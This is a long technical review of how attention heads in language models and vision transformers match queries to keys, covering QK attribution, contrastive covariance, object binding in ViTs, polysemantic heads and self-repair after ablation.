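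When asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answered "B". According to Luger and colleagues, the main query feature in the relevant attention heads represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and the main key feature represents a correct answer. The query-side bias also interacts with the "correct answer" features, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers even without a multiple-choice question. One of these heads has a wider role on other kinds of text.

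Kamath and colleagues tested the match by weakening the "correct answer" features in the keys for option B, and in two further tests they also added these features to the keys for A or C. The model's answer changed as they adjusted the features. This supports the claim that the heads use these features to find the answer, but it doesn't explain how the model decides which option to mark as correct. The graph showed contributions from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms hid the rest of the path.

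### Checking whether a statement is true

The model answered "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red". They had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Similar "banana" features contributed to both answers, through different heads.

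One group, the concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together. The other group, the discordance heads, attends when they don't. The same pair of features has opposite effects on their scores:

| Query feature | Key feature | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raised | Lowered |
| Red | Banana | Lowered | Raised |

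The two kinds of head also produce different outputs once they attend. Concordance heads turn information about the banana into features for a plausible property, which lead to "Yes", while discordance heads turn it into features for a statement that doesn't fit, which lead to "No". A graph with fixed attention weights shows that "banana" contributed to the answer in both cases, but it doesn't show the crucial comparison, which takes place in the query-key match.

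Kamath and colleagues tested this account on the yellow prompt by changing only the query-side input to these heads. They strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the model's answer became "No", even when the changes were moderate.

Other experiments scaled the heads' outputs. Scaling a single head of either kind was enough to reverse the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" with the concordance heads took more scaling than changing "Yes" to "No" with the discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of the statement, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

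The same heads also respond to arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", the query contains a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5. This feature interacts with "5" or "6" in the key, with opposite signs in the two groups of heads. As in the banana example, the researchers found no clear sign that the model calculates the answer first. The model seems to check whether 23 has a property that adding 5 would produce.

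The two groups also differ in their weights. The QK matrix has mostly positive eigenvalues in the concordance heads and mostly negative ones in the discordance heads. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it maps onto itself. In a QK matrix, a direction present at both positions raises the score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative. This agrees with the attributions without using the SAE features. It is still unclear how many kinds of property these heads can check.

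### Comparing matched and mismatched pairs

The contrastive covariance method of Lee and colleagues doesn't need a trained dictionary. The researcher chooses a feature, such as colour, and collects queries and keys in which it matches and others in which it doesn't. For each pair, the method multiplies every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a table q k^T with d_head rows and d_head columns. It averages these tables over each set and takes the difference:

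ΔC = average of q k^T over matched pairs − average of q k^T over mismatched pairs

Suppose a head has two dimensions. The first encodes colour, as 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second encodes size, as 1 for large and −1 for small. The two properties vary independently, but size matches in every pair we collect. If colour matches too, the average table has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If colour differs, the rows are (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting the second table from the first gives rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), so the part due to size cancels and only colour remains.

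In the SVD of this difference, the query directions of the strongest modes span the part of the query that carries the feature, and the key directions span the part of the key that carries it. The number of dimensions the feature occupies, called its rank, is the number of modes needed to account for 99 per cent of the sum of squared strengths. In the colour example, the rank is 1.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task with a known answer. They trained a single head to pick out one of 16 items using two hidden variables, then output the item's label. The head had 8 or 16 dimensions, and they varied the number of dimensions, or rank, of each variable. The method recovered both ranks as long as their sum didn't exceed the head's dimensions. When it did, the head stored the variables in overlapping directions, and the recovered ranks no longer matched the true ones.

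They also tested the directions by swapping part of the keys of two items, A and B:

new key A = key A + P (key B − key A)

Here P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the feature's directions. Key B changes in the same way, and the rest of both keys stays the same. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention from the original item to the other one. Swapping random parts with the same number of dimensions had a much smaller effect.

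They then applied the method to two kinds of heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. Filter heads attend to items of a requested category. The other heads help find which box contains an object, in lists of nine objects and their boxes. The table shows how they chose the pairs and what they found.

| Feature | Matched key | Mismatched key | Rank | Attention moved by a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | An item of the requested category | An item of another category | 1 for each category | Much, but not all |
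| Order | The box with the same place in the list as the requested object | A box in another place | Usually 2 or 3 | Some |
| Lexical identity | The requested object's box | The box of an object named in an altered question | Usually 9 or 10 | Some |

Swapping the order and lexical parts together moved most of the attention, while random swaps of the same size had a negligible effect. The researchers repeated the category and box swaps in Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

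The attention that didn't move suggests that the heads also match on properties outside the chosen features. The swaps are still good evidence that the heads use these directions, because each swap changes only a few dimensions of the keys. The category swap changed five, one each for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries.

The rank of 1 for each category is weaker evidence about how the head represents categories, because it may partly reflect how the pairs were chosen. Each difference matrix uses queries for only one category. If those queries were all identical, the matrix would be the outer product of that query and the difference between two average keys, which always has rank 1. The order and lexical ranks are more informative because their queries vary in the property being studied. These ranks also levelled off as the researchers added more objects, so they aren't simply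 the number of objects in the list.

Contrastive covariance can also divide an attention score into parts. Lee and colleagues split a query into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder, and multiply each by the key. If the order and lexical directions overlap, the overlap counts towards whichever part the researchers remove first. In one example, the lexical part contributed more than the order part, and each also raised the score of a wrong box. Such errors may not be visible in the final attention weights. A large remainder would mean that the chosen features explain little of the score.

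### A dictionary or a hypothesis?

QK attribution requires an SAE for each layer studied, and a person has to interpret its features, but it can find a match that nobody was looking for. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana, but found the concordance and discordance heads instead. Contrastive covariance doesn't require training SAEs, but a researcher who collected pairs only to test for recalled colours could have missed those heads.

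An SAE feature is a single direction, while contrastive covariance can find a property that occupies several dimensions. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues warn that sparse dictionaries can break such structures apart. For example, other researchers had found that transformers represent numbers along a helix and use this shape for addition, but attribution graphs of the same task showed many separate features for particular combinations of numbers. QK attribution might similarly use many feature pairs to describe the order of items in a list, which contrastive covariance finds in two or three dimensions.

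But the chosen pairs can group information into features that the model doesn't use. In their toy task, Lee and colleagues treated each hidden variable as one feature, while the head split it into independent parts. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) instead describes training a dictionary on the query-key interaction itself. Separate dictionaries for queries and keys would show which concepts are present, but not which query features match which key features.

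UNPACK (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026, *Every Component Is a Lookup*) uses a single run of the model to divide attention scores among the earlier heads and MLPs that wrote to the residual stream. It needs neither a dictionary nor a hypothesis about features. To estimate how much a component affects a later head, it calculates the component's contribution to the score at every position and takes the standard deviation, so a contribution that is the same everywhere counts as zero.

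To check these estimates, they removed one component's output from the input to later attention layers and measured the change in perplexity. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the estimates and the changes in perplexity was between 0.72 and 0.96 across Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These correlations include results from a similar test on MLPs.

UNPACK also ranked the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small first among the inputs to the name movers' queries. These heads steer attention away from a repeated name. The ranking agrees with the earlier patching experiments, but it identifies a component, such as a head in layer 8, and not the property that the component wrote.

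A component can make a large contribution without causing the behaviour under study. In GPT-2 small, first-layer components received high ratings even on prompts without a repeated name, while the known circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on those prompts. Chen and colleagues needed matched control prompts to see this difference, and some tasks have no obvious control.

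### What a list of feature pairs leaves out

An attribution explains one score, but the attention weight depends on how that score compares with others. One way to account for this is to subtract the terms at one position from those at another. In the "Aunt Mary" example, "Sue" and "went" share the term worth 3, so only the aunt term explains why "Sue" has 2.7 times the weight. Someone who looked only at the score of "Sue" would name the shared term as the main reason. However, the right comparison isn't always obvious.

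*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and tried to explain when its features become active. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address. This is a skip-gram rule, which requires one token to appear somewhere before another. But if the text also contains "twitter", the "com" token attends to "twitter" instead, and the feature weakens. The query-key score between "com" and "://" can be just as high with or without "twitter", so an attribution of that score alone would not explain why the feature weakens.

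The researchers call this an absence rule, because the feature also depends on "twitter" not being there. When they added words that should draw attention away to examples that fitted various skip-gram rules, the features weakened further with each added copy. They also found counting rules, in which a feature depends on how often a word appears; one feature tends to be stronger when "games" occurs several times.

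Rules could describe a head's behaviour on all text, whereas a QK attribution covers one pair of positions. An SAE with 24,576 features allows about 604 million feature pairs, so Friedman and colleagues consider only 10,000 candidates for each output feature. For most output features, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to predict fairly well when the feature is active, but the predictions were worse in later layers. The test was also favourable because it compared the strongest examples of a feature with random texts in which it was absent.

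Reconstruction errors are another problem, because even a good reconstruction can fail to explain much of the score. Suppose the stream is (10, 1) at both positions and the SAE reconstructs (10, 0). The error, (0, 1), has about 1 per cent of the stream's squared length. But if the QK matrix has rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 10), the score before division is 0.1 × 100 + 10 × 1 = 20, and half of it comes from the error. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review reports that errors often prevent researchers from tracing the important parts of a circuit.

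Even a complete attribution might not reveal the general rule a head follows. The review compares an attribution graph to a record of a program's execution, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. In an example from Luger and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a year such as 1776 as the tokens "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second token to the first. The attributions pair a feature for the three digits with a feature for "1", which suggests that the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. But when the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

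Researchers outside Anthropic can now run similar tests on a public model, Qwen3-1.7B. In 2025, nobody had reproduced Kamath and colleagues' extension on open models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides a related method, developed by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The method replaces the attention layers with sparse attention features and lists the query and key features that contribute most to where each of these features attends.

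## Do image patches attend to similar patches or to different ones?

Suppose a photograph shows a person holding a fish. A patch on the fish's tail could read from the rest of the fish, which would make the vectors of the fish's patches more alike. It could also read from the person's hand, which would add the information that someone is holding the fish. Researchers call reading from the same object "grouping" and reading from other objects or the background "contextualising".

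Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue for grouping. They treat the dot product of a query and a key as a measure of how similar two patches are, so each layer should pull a patch's vector towards those of similar patches. They tested this with images of simple shapes in four rows. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one property, such as hue, size or orientation. For each dimension of an attention layer's output, they took the average value for each group, A and B, and calculated:

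grouping index = |A − B| / (A + B)

If the average is 0.6 for red shapes and 0.2 for blue ones, the index is 0.5. In a standard ViT, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer for every property, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer.

This is weak evidence about which patches attend to which. The index can't be negative, so any difference between the groups raises it above zero. It also describes the layer's output, which depends on the values as well as the attention weights. Even if every patch attended only to itself, a head could still output different vectors for red and blue shapes. The argument from the dot product is also incomplete. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so a QK matrix can match one property at the query with a different property at the key, as an earlier example showed.

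### Attention to objects and background

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the attention weights themselves in 16 models from six families: the original ViT, DeiT, CLIP, DINO, SimMIM and I-JEPA. Their 2,001 photographs each show a group of similar objects and one that stands out, for example by its colour. In each photograph, they chose one patch on the odd object and one on a similar object. They added up each patch's attention to the odd object, to the other objects and to the background.

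In most models, patches in early layers attended mainly to their own kind of object. In deeper layers, patches attended more to the background or to the other kind of object. SimMIM, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, instead attended more to the same kind of object in later layers. It no longer did so after further training on classification.

The shift with depth could occur because heads become less selective, rather than because late layers attend selectively to context. If the background covers 70 per cent of a photograph, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives it 70 per cent of the weight and can seem to favour it. Background patches can also be attention sinks. The results for "the same object" are ambiguous as well. If one apple in a group is red and the rest are green, attention from one green apple to another counts as attention to the same object.

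### Colour, brightness and position

A preference for the same object in early layers may come from simpler matches. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, looked for such matches by placing a head's queries and keys from many images in one plot, where pairs with high scores tend to lie close together. Two adjustments make the plots easier to read without changing any attention weights. Adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, and multiplying the queries by a number while dividing the keys by the same number leaves every dot product unchanged. For ViT-32, a model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the correlation between dot product and distance in the original space was −0.87 on ordinary photographs, so that distance is a good but imperfect guide to the score.

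Yeh and colleagues gave this model artificial images of colour and brightness gradients. One head arranged black-and-white patches by brightness, and another arranged coloured patches by hue. In both heads, patches attended most to patches of the same brightness or colour, wherever these were in the image. For images of waves, a third head arranged patches by the spacing and angle of the stripes.

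Other heads attended to patches based on position. Four heads in the first two layers attended to the nearest patch on the left, right, above or below. In layers 3 and 4, similar heads attended to a whole row or column.

Neither kind of match requires the head to recognise an object. A head that matches hue would connect two red cars as readily as two parts of one car. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so a head that always reads from the patch on its left would score well on Pan and colleagues' measure in early layers. The plots for ViT-32 covered only ten images per head and involved no interventions, so they show what these heads can match on but not how much the model depends on those matches.

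### Similarity in the weights

Pan and colleagues also looked for grouping in the QK matrix, using the cosine between the query and key directions of each singular mode. The cosine is 1 if the mode matches a property with itself, 0 if its two directions are perpendicular, and negative if they point away from each other. They averaged the cosines, giving more weight to stronger modes:

average cosine = (s_1 cos_1 + s_2 cos_2 + …) / (s_1 + s_2 + …)

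For example, if three modes have strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and cosines of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, the average is 2.7 / 6 = 0.45, which doesn't show that the third mode pairs partly opposite directions. But unlike the individual cosines, the average stays the same even when modes have equal strength and their directions are not uniquely determined, because its numerator always equals the sum of the QK matrix's diagonal entries.

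The average cosine was high in early layers and fell with depth, in some models to zero in the middle layers. In several models, it rose again in the last few layers. These were the pretrained SimMIM, the DINO and DeiT models, and the very large ViTs. (The paper's introduction describes this exception as a rise in attention to dissimilar patches, but its detailed results describe a rise in attention to similar ones.)

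Pan and colleagues suggest that the last layers reflect the training task. Filling in a hidden patch requires consistency with similar patches, while classification requires information from different parts of the scene. DeiT is trained on labels, but it also learns to imitate a teacher model. SimMIM supports the explanation, because its late rise disappeared after training on classification. I-JEPA fits less well, because it learns without labels, by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of an image, yet its main network showed no late rise. The separate network that makes these predictions, which is used only in training, had high cosines throughout. Pan and colleagues propose that the training task may have its effect mainly in this prediction network.

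To see what individual modes match, they searched ImageNet for the images with the largest products of query-side and key-side strength. In early layers, the modes mostly represented colour, texture or position. The table shows four modes from later layers of a DINO model.

| Layer | Head | Mode | Query side | Key side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | An animal's face | Eyes, nose and mouth |
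| 7 | 2 | 3 | The lower part of a car | The upper part and the wheels |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | A fish or another object in someone's hand | The person |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | A kettle | The background |

The car mode is hard to classify as either grouping or contextualising because its patches look different but belong to the same object. A head can therefore group parts of an object without matching similar patches. The fish mode is a clearer example of contextualising. Pan and colleagues suggest that it could add an attribute such as "being held", but they did not test this by removing the mode.

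They also checked how often the two sides of a mode highlight the same object in ADE20K, a set of photographs with outlined objects. This happened more often in early layers than in late ones, although the models varied considerably. Like the examples in the table, this check used only the five images that best fit each mode.

### Perpendicular directions can match similar patches

A low cosine in the weights doesn't prove that a head attends to dissimilar patches, because the result also depends on which properties occur together in real images. Suppose one direction encodes fur, a perpendicular direction encodes brown, and a mode of strength 1 pairs fur at the query with brown at the key. Its cosine is 0. If every dog patch is both furry and brown, with the vector (2, 2), and every grass patch is neither, with the vector (0, 0), then a dog patch gives the following scores before division:

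to another dog patch: 2 × 1 × 2 = 4

to a grass patch: 2 × 1 × 0 = 0

The head attends to patches identical to the query, although the mode pairs perpendicular directions.

Conversely, a mode with a cosine of 1 can favor a dissimilar patch. Suppose the mode pairs the first direction with itself and the query's patch is (1, 5). An identical patch gets a score of 1, while the patch (2, −5) gets a score of 2. The head therefore attends more to the second patch, even though its vector points in nearly the opposite direction to the query's, with a cosine of −0.84.

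We can state the general condition by averaging the score that patches give themselves through one mode:

average self-score = s × average of (x · u)(v · x) = s × u^T C v

Here C is the average of x x^T over all patches. If the patches' vectors are spread evenly in all directions, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the average self-score is proportional to the cosine between u and v. In the dog example, if half the patches are dog and half are grass, every entry of C is 2. The average self-score is then 2, even though the cosine between u and v is 0.

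Pan and colleagues found that the activation vectors in all their models tend to point in a common direction, so two random vectors have a positive cosine on average. When they used this average as a baseline, the decline with depth remained, but attention looked less biased towards similar patches. This baseline doesn't account for specific properties that occur together, such as being furry and being brown.

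Weighting by strength is another weakness because, as in the text models described earlier, a strong mode can have little effect on real inputs.

The decline in cosine and the decline in attention to the same object still support each other, because the two measurements have different weaknesses. The cosine doesn't depend on how much of an image the background covers, while the attention weights come from real photographs. SimMIM before further training stands out in both. Together, they are fairly good evidence that many ViTs rely less on similarity in deeper layers, but they don't show that those layers specifically attend to context.

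### Separating content from position

A mode may look as if it matches objects when it really matches places, or the reverse. Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, try to separate the two by splitting each patch's vector into three parts:

x = mean + position + content

The mean is the average over all images and positions. The position part is the average at one position minus the overall mean, and the content part is what remains. For example, suppose one entry of the vector averages 5 overall and 7 in the top left corner. If its value in the top left corner of a particular image is 10, the mean is 5, the position part is 2 and the content part is 3.

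Substituting these parts for both the query's patch and the key's patch splits a mode's contribution into nine terms. The term for content at both positions, for instance, is:

(content_q · u) s (v · content_k)

Doshi and colleagues measured the size of these terms by their squares, which they call energy. They combined terms that differ only in which part belongs to the query, leaving six kinds of interaction. They used 5,000 ImageNet images to compare ViT-B/16, which was trained on labels, with DINOv2-B/14, which was trained without them.

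In both DINOv2 and ViT-B/16, content–content interactions had the most energy, followed by content–position interactions. DINOv2 had more content–position energy than ViT-B/16 in every layer, and it spread its content interactions over more modes. It also preserved the image's layout more clearly. Its position parts still formed a two-dimensional grid in the last layers, while those in ViT-B/16 had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5.

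Most modes specialised in one kind of interaction. Some connected an ear to a snout, for example, while others produced a left-to-right gradient regardless of the image. The main text reports that whole heads specialise in the same way, but the appendix attributes the finer specialisation to individual modes, with different modes in the same head supporting different interactions. A label such as "content head" may therefore describe most, but not all, of what a head does.

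These results don't settle whether patches attend to similar ones, because an ear and a snout have different content. The energies also don't translate directly into attention weights, because a term whose key component is the mean adds the same amount to every score for a given query, and the softmax cancels it.

The names "position part" and "content part" are also imprecise. If sky usually appears at the top of a photograph, information about sky enters the position part. The content part can contain any information about location that varies between images, such as where a patch lies on a dog. Doshi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify a patch's position from its content part, and these did no better than chance. But the content part averages zero at every position by construction, which leaves a linear classifier nothing to use, so the test can't rule out more complex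 traces of position.

The paper is also inconsistent about how closely the query and key directions align. According to the main text, alignment is high in ViT-B/16 and lower in DINOv2, especially in the middle layers. According to the plot's caption, both models go from high alignment in early layers to nearly perpendicular directions in late ones, with negative cosines in ViT-B/16. Ignoring the sign could explain part of the difference, since exactly opposite directions can also count as aligned, but it wouldn't explain how directions can be both closely aligned and nearly perpendicular. The caption agrees better with Pan and colleagues' results, and the sentence in the main text is not reliable evidence that late layers of ViT-B/16 match similar patches.

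### Telling one object from another

Grouping by object requires more than grouping by category. If a photograph contains two zebras, a model has to connect each head to the right legs, a task known as object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the residual stream contains the necessary information. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to decide whether two patches x and y belong to the same object:

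probability = σ(x^T W y + b)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, W is a learned matrix and b is a learned constant. The score has the same form as an attention score, except that swapping the two patches must not change it.

On ADE20K, the probe was right for 90.2 per cent of patch pairs in DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". Accuracy was 84.2 per cent for a ViT trained on labels, 82.9 per cent for CLIP and 76.3 per cent for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. A probe that first assigned each patch to a category and then compared the categories was less accurate than one that compared the patches directly. In an image with three red cars and a red boat, the probe separated the cars best in the middle layers, while in later layers it increasingly classified patches from different cars as the same object.

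*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found a strong effect of distance that an overall accuracy of this kind does not show. For two patches of the same large object in DINOv3, the probe's average probability that they belonged together fell from 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart to 0.50 when they were 22 to 32 apart. Many pairs from the same object are close together, so a probe can have high overall accuracy without recognizing that an object's distant parts belong together. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories.

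Attention doesn't necessarily use this information. In the middle layers of DINOv2, Li and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 and 0.20 between the probe's scores and attention weights. In layer 18, they also changed the part of the stream that the probe reads, either by shuffling it between patches or by replacing it with the average for the patch's true object. The table gives the results after they retrained the segmentation networks. The first two rows measure overlap with the correct regions (higher is better), and the last gives DINO's training loss (lower is better).

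| Measure | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled | Half replaced by object average | Fully replaced by object average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions by category | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% | 44.9% | 43.6% |
| Individual objects | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| Training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 | – | – |

Shuffling worsened all three measures, and the true object averages helped most with individual objects, as we would expect if this part of the stream carries object identity. But that part may also carry other information that shuffling destroys, and the averages add information from human-drawn outlines. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance. The experiment also doesn't test whether queries and keys use the information.

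Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, found heads that may help to create it. They moved a patch on the edge of a coloured blob in and out of line with its neighbours. Certain heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended to the patch most when its edge continued the neighbours' outline. Rotating the patch without otherwise changing its pixels reduced this attention. These heads respond to how two patches fit together, which is different from how similar they look. Removing the five most sensitive heads before the probed layer often lowered the probe's accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. This effect was often more selective than that of removing random heads. The probe was far better than chance even on scrambled blobs, so models also use other cues.

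### Reading from the same place

Patches of one object can share a pattern of attention without attending to each other. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) examines this in eight ViTs. To remove easier cues, it compares pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, matched for distance and direction. Performance is the probability that a same-object pair scores higher than a two-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Without the matching, distance alone reached 0.79.

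Similarity between two patches' residual streams scored only 0.55 to 0.63, depending on the model. The best measure based on queries, keys or attention weights scored 0.62 to 0.81, using heads that the researchers had selected on other images. In those heads, the values were better at distinguishing categories, so a head's attention can depend on one individual's location while its output mainly carries the category, such as zebra.

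In nearly every model and dataset, whether two patches attended to the same places was a better sign that they belonged together than whether they attended to each other. A patch's attention address is the average location of its attention weights. In DINOv2, addresses distinguished between people with a score of 0.935, even when the patches came from different body parts, such as a head and a torso. Identical copies of a zebra had different addresses, and moving one copy moved its address too. However, a patch may not attend to the location of its address at all. If half of its attention is on the left of the image and half on the right, its address is in the middle.

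One DINOv2 head in layer 10 suggests how this works. The researchers averaged its keys at each position over many images and found that a quadratic function of row and column captured 91 per cent of the variation between positions, compared with 67 per cent for a linear function. A linear score such as 4c, where c is the column, is always highest at one edge of the image, while a quadratic score such as 4c − c² can peak inside it, in this case at column 2. A query can therefore give a particular region the highest scores through how it weights these terms. This is an example of the content–position interactions that Doshi and colleagues found to be stronger in DINOv2.

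Editing only this part of the query redirected the head towards another individual in DINOv2 and most of the other models tested. Grouping patches by the same part of the query also separated objects of the same category much better than grouping them by their final vectors (0.615 against 0.289, where 1 is perfect). The final vectors may separate individuals less well because they represent category more strongly. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026), though, more similar patches tended to lie on the same object, and DINO-trained models best matched people's judgements of whether two dots were on one object. Similarity therefore helps show which patches belong together, but it can't separate two identical zebras, and this head seems to use position to tell them apart.

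## Does a head's role on one task hold on other inputs?

Researchers usually name a head after its behaviour on one kind of prompt, and the name may not fit what the head does on other text. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) notes that a head identified by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick didn't generalise well to data from more domains. The heads they found were closely tied to geography.

A head's label can change even within one task, just as the ACC++ circuits for sentences with two names depended on the order of the names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labelled heads by their attention statistics on an induction task. Between 77 and 87 per cent of the labels agreed across different samples of inputs. Halving or doubling the labelling thresholds changed 7 to 35 per cent of the labels.

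HeadVis, a tool from Anthropic, helps researchers check a head's label against ordinary text. It shows the passages from a broad dataset in which the head attends most strongly, and can break down any of the attention scores by feature pair. Luger and colleagues used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Induction on sounds

The head described earlier that matches "gleam" with "dream" by rhyme also performs ordinary induction. When "I'm" repeats, the head attends from the second "'m" to the token that followed the first "I'm".

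The usual induction score looks for repeated tokens, so it measures only ordinary induction. By this score, Claude 3.5 Haiku has induction heads at all depths, but those in early layers often copy exact sequences, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Luger and colleagues found heads that match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". All of these count as induction heads if the match can be between features instead of tokens.

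### One head with three behaviours

Another of the four heads helps predict line breaks. It attends from one line break to an earlier one and, with help from heads in the previous layer, measures the width of the line. On ordinary text, it also connects the pieces of words and years that the tokenizer has split, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" and from "776" to "1" in "1776". These three behaviours account for most of the examples Luger and colleagues saw.

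In a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. This is good evidence that the head itself treats the three cases differently, and so is polysemantic, but it is not proof, because vectors can differ along directions that have no effect on the scores. A more direct test would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check whether together they reproduce the original.

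A polysemantic head is less of a problem for the rest of the network than a polysemantic neuron, because a head can write the output of each behaviour along a different direction. Later layers can then distinguish the behaviours using that head's output alone, whereas a neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

Knowing this head's three behaviours still doesn't tell us exactly when each one occurs. It connects the two parts of a year strongly only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that its feature pairs didn't show.

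### From multiple-choice answers to relevant content

Kamath and colleagues first described the third head as one that finds the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but the passages where it attends most strongly contain no such questions. In other text, the head helps the model classify the sentiment of a passage or follow a dialogue between two speakers. The key features mark some content as relevant, the query features represent that the model is about to produce content of that kind, and the OV circuit copies the marked content.

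This could be one general behaviour or many similar ones. The features differ from case to case, and the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. But the queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

The key matrix is further evidence of a single behaviour. The features that mark relevant content in different contexts are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them to similar directions. Suppose "correct answer" is (1, 0), "relevant sentiment" is (0, 1), and the key matrix has the single row (1, 1). Both features then produce a key of 1, so a query that matches one also matches the other. In the line-break head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature after the key matrix mapped them were all about years.

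Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as an exception.

### Places that don't belong together

The fourth head attends mainly between place names, along with some names of people and sports teams. In one passage, it attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head avoids attending between things that belong together, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression.

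To test this, they generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all are in one country, when one is in another country. In 98 per cent of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head does this by lowering the scores of the matching cities. After subtracting the averages, the researchers found a mean cosine of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and of 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive cosine (0.17), so the query and key matrices reverse the sign. Suppose the four matching cities each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0. The foreign city then gets 65 per cent of the weight among the five and each of the others gets 9 per cent, although nothing in the foreign city's key matches the query.

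The pattern is much harder to recognise in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples don't involve places, and others connect places in the same region. In one passage, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. In the QK attribution, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The passage describes a trip to Zambia and mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written Zambian features at "a".

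When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, and the median was 0.27 with the 51 other African countries. This supports the explanation, since the weight was lowest when the places matched. But 0.27 is far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries can't be the only reason for the original weight. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what this head does with places.

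Other researchers can now make similar checks on public models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### What removing a head can hide

Looking at a head's attention on ordinary text doesn't show whether the model depends on the head. Removing the head to test this can mislead, because other components may compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair.

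In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next token, then removed the layer and measured how much the score fell. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since removing a layer can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers it was smaller.

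Two kinds of response explain the difference. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, lowered it by less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for most of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 developed backup heads because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

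Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they removed single heads on a broad sample of text. They define it as:

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the correct answer's score.

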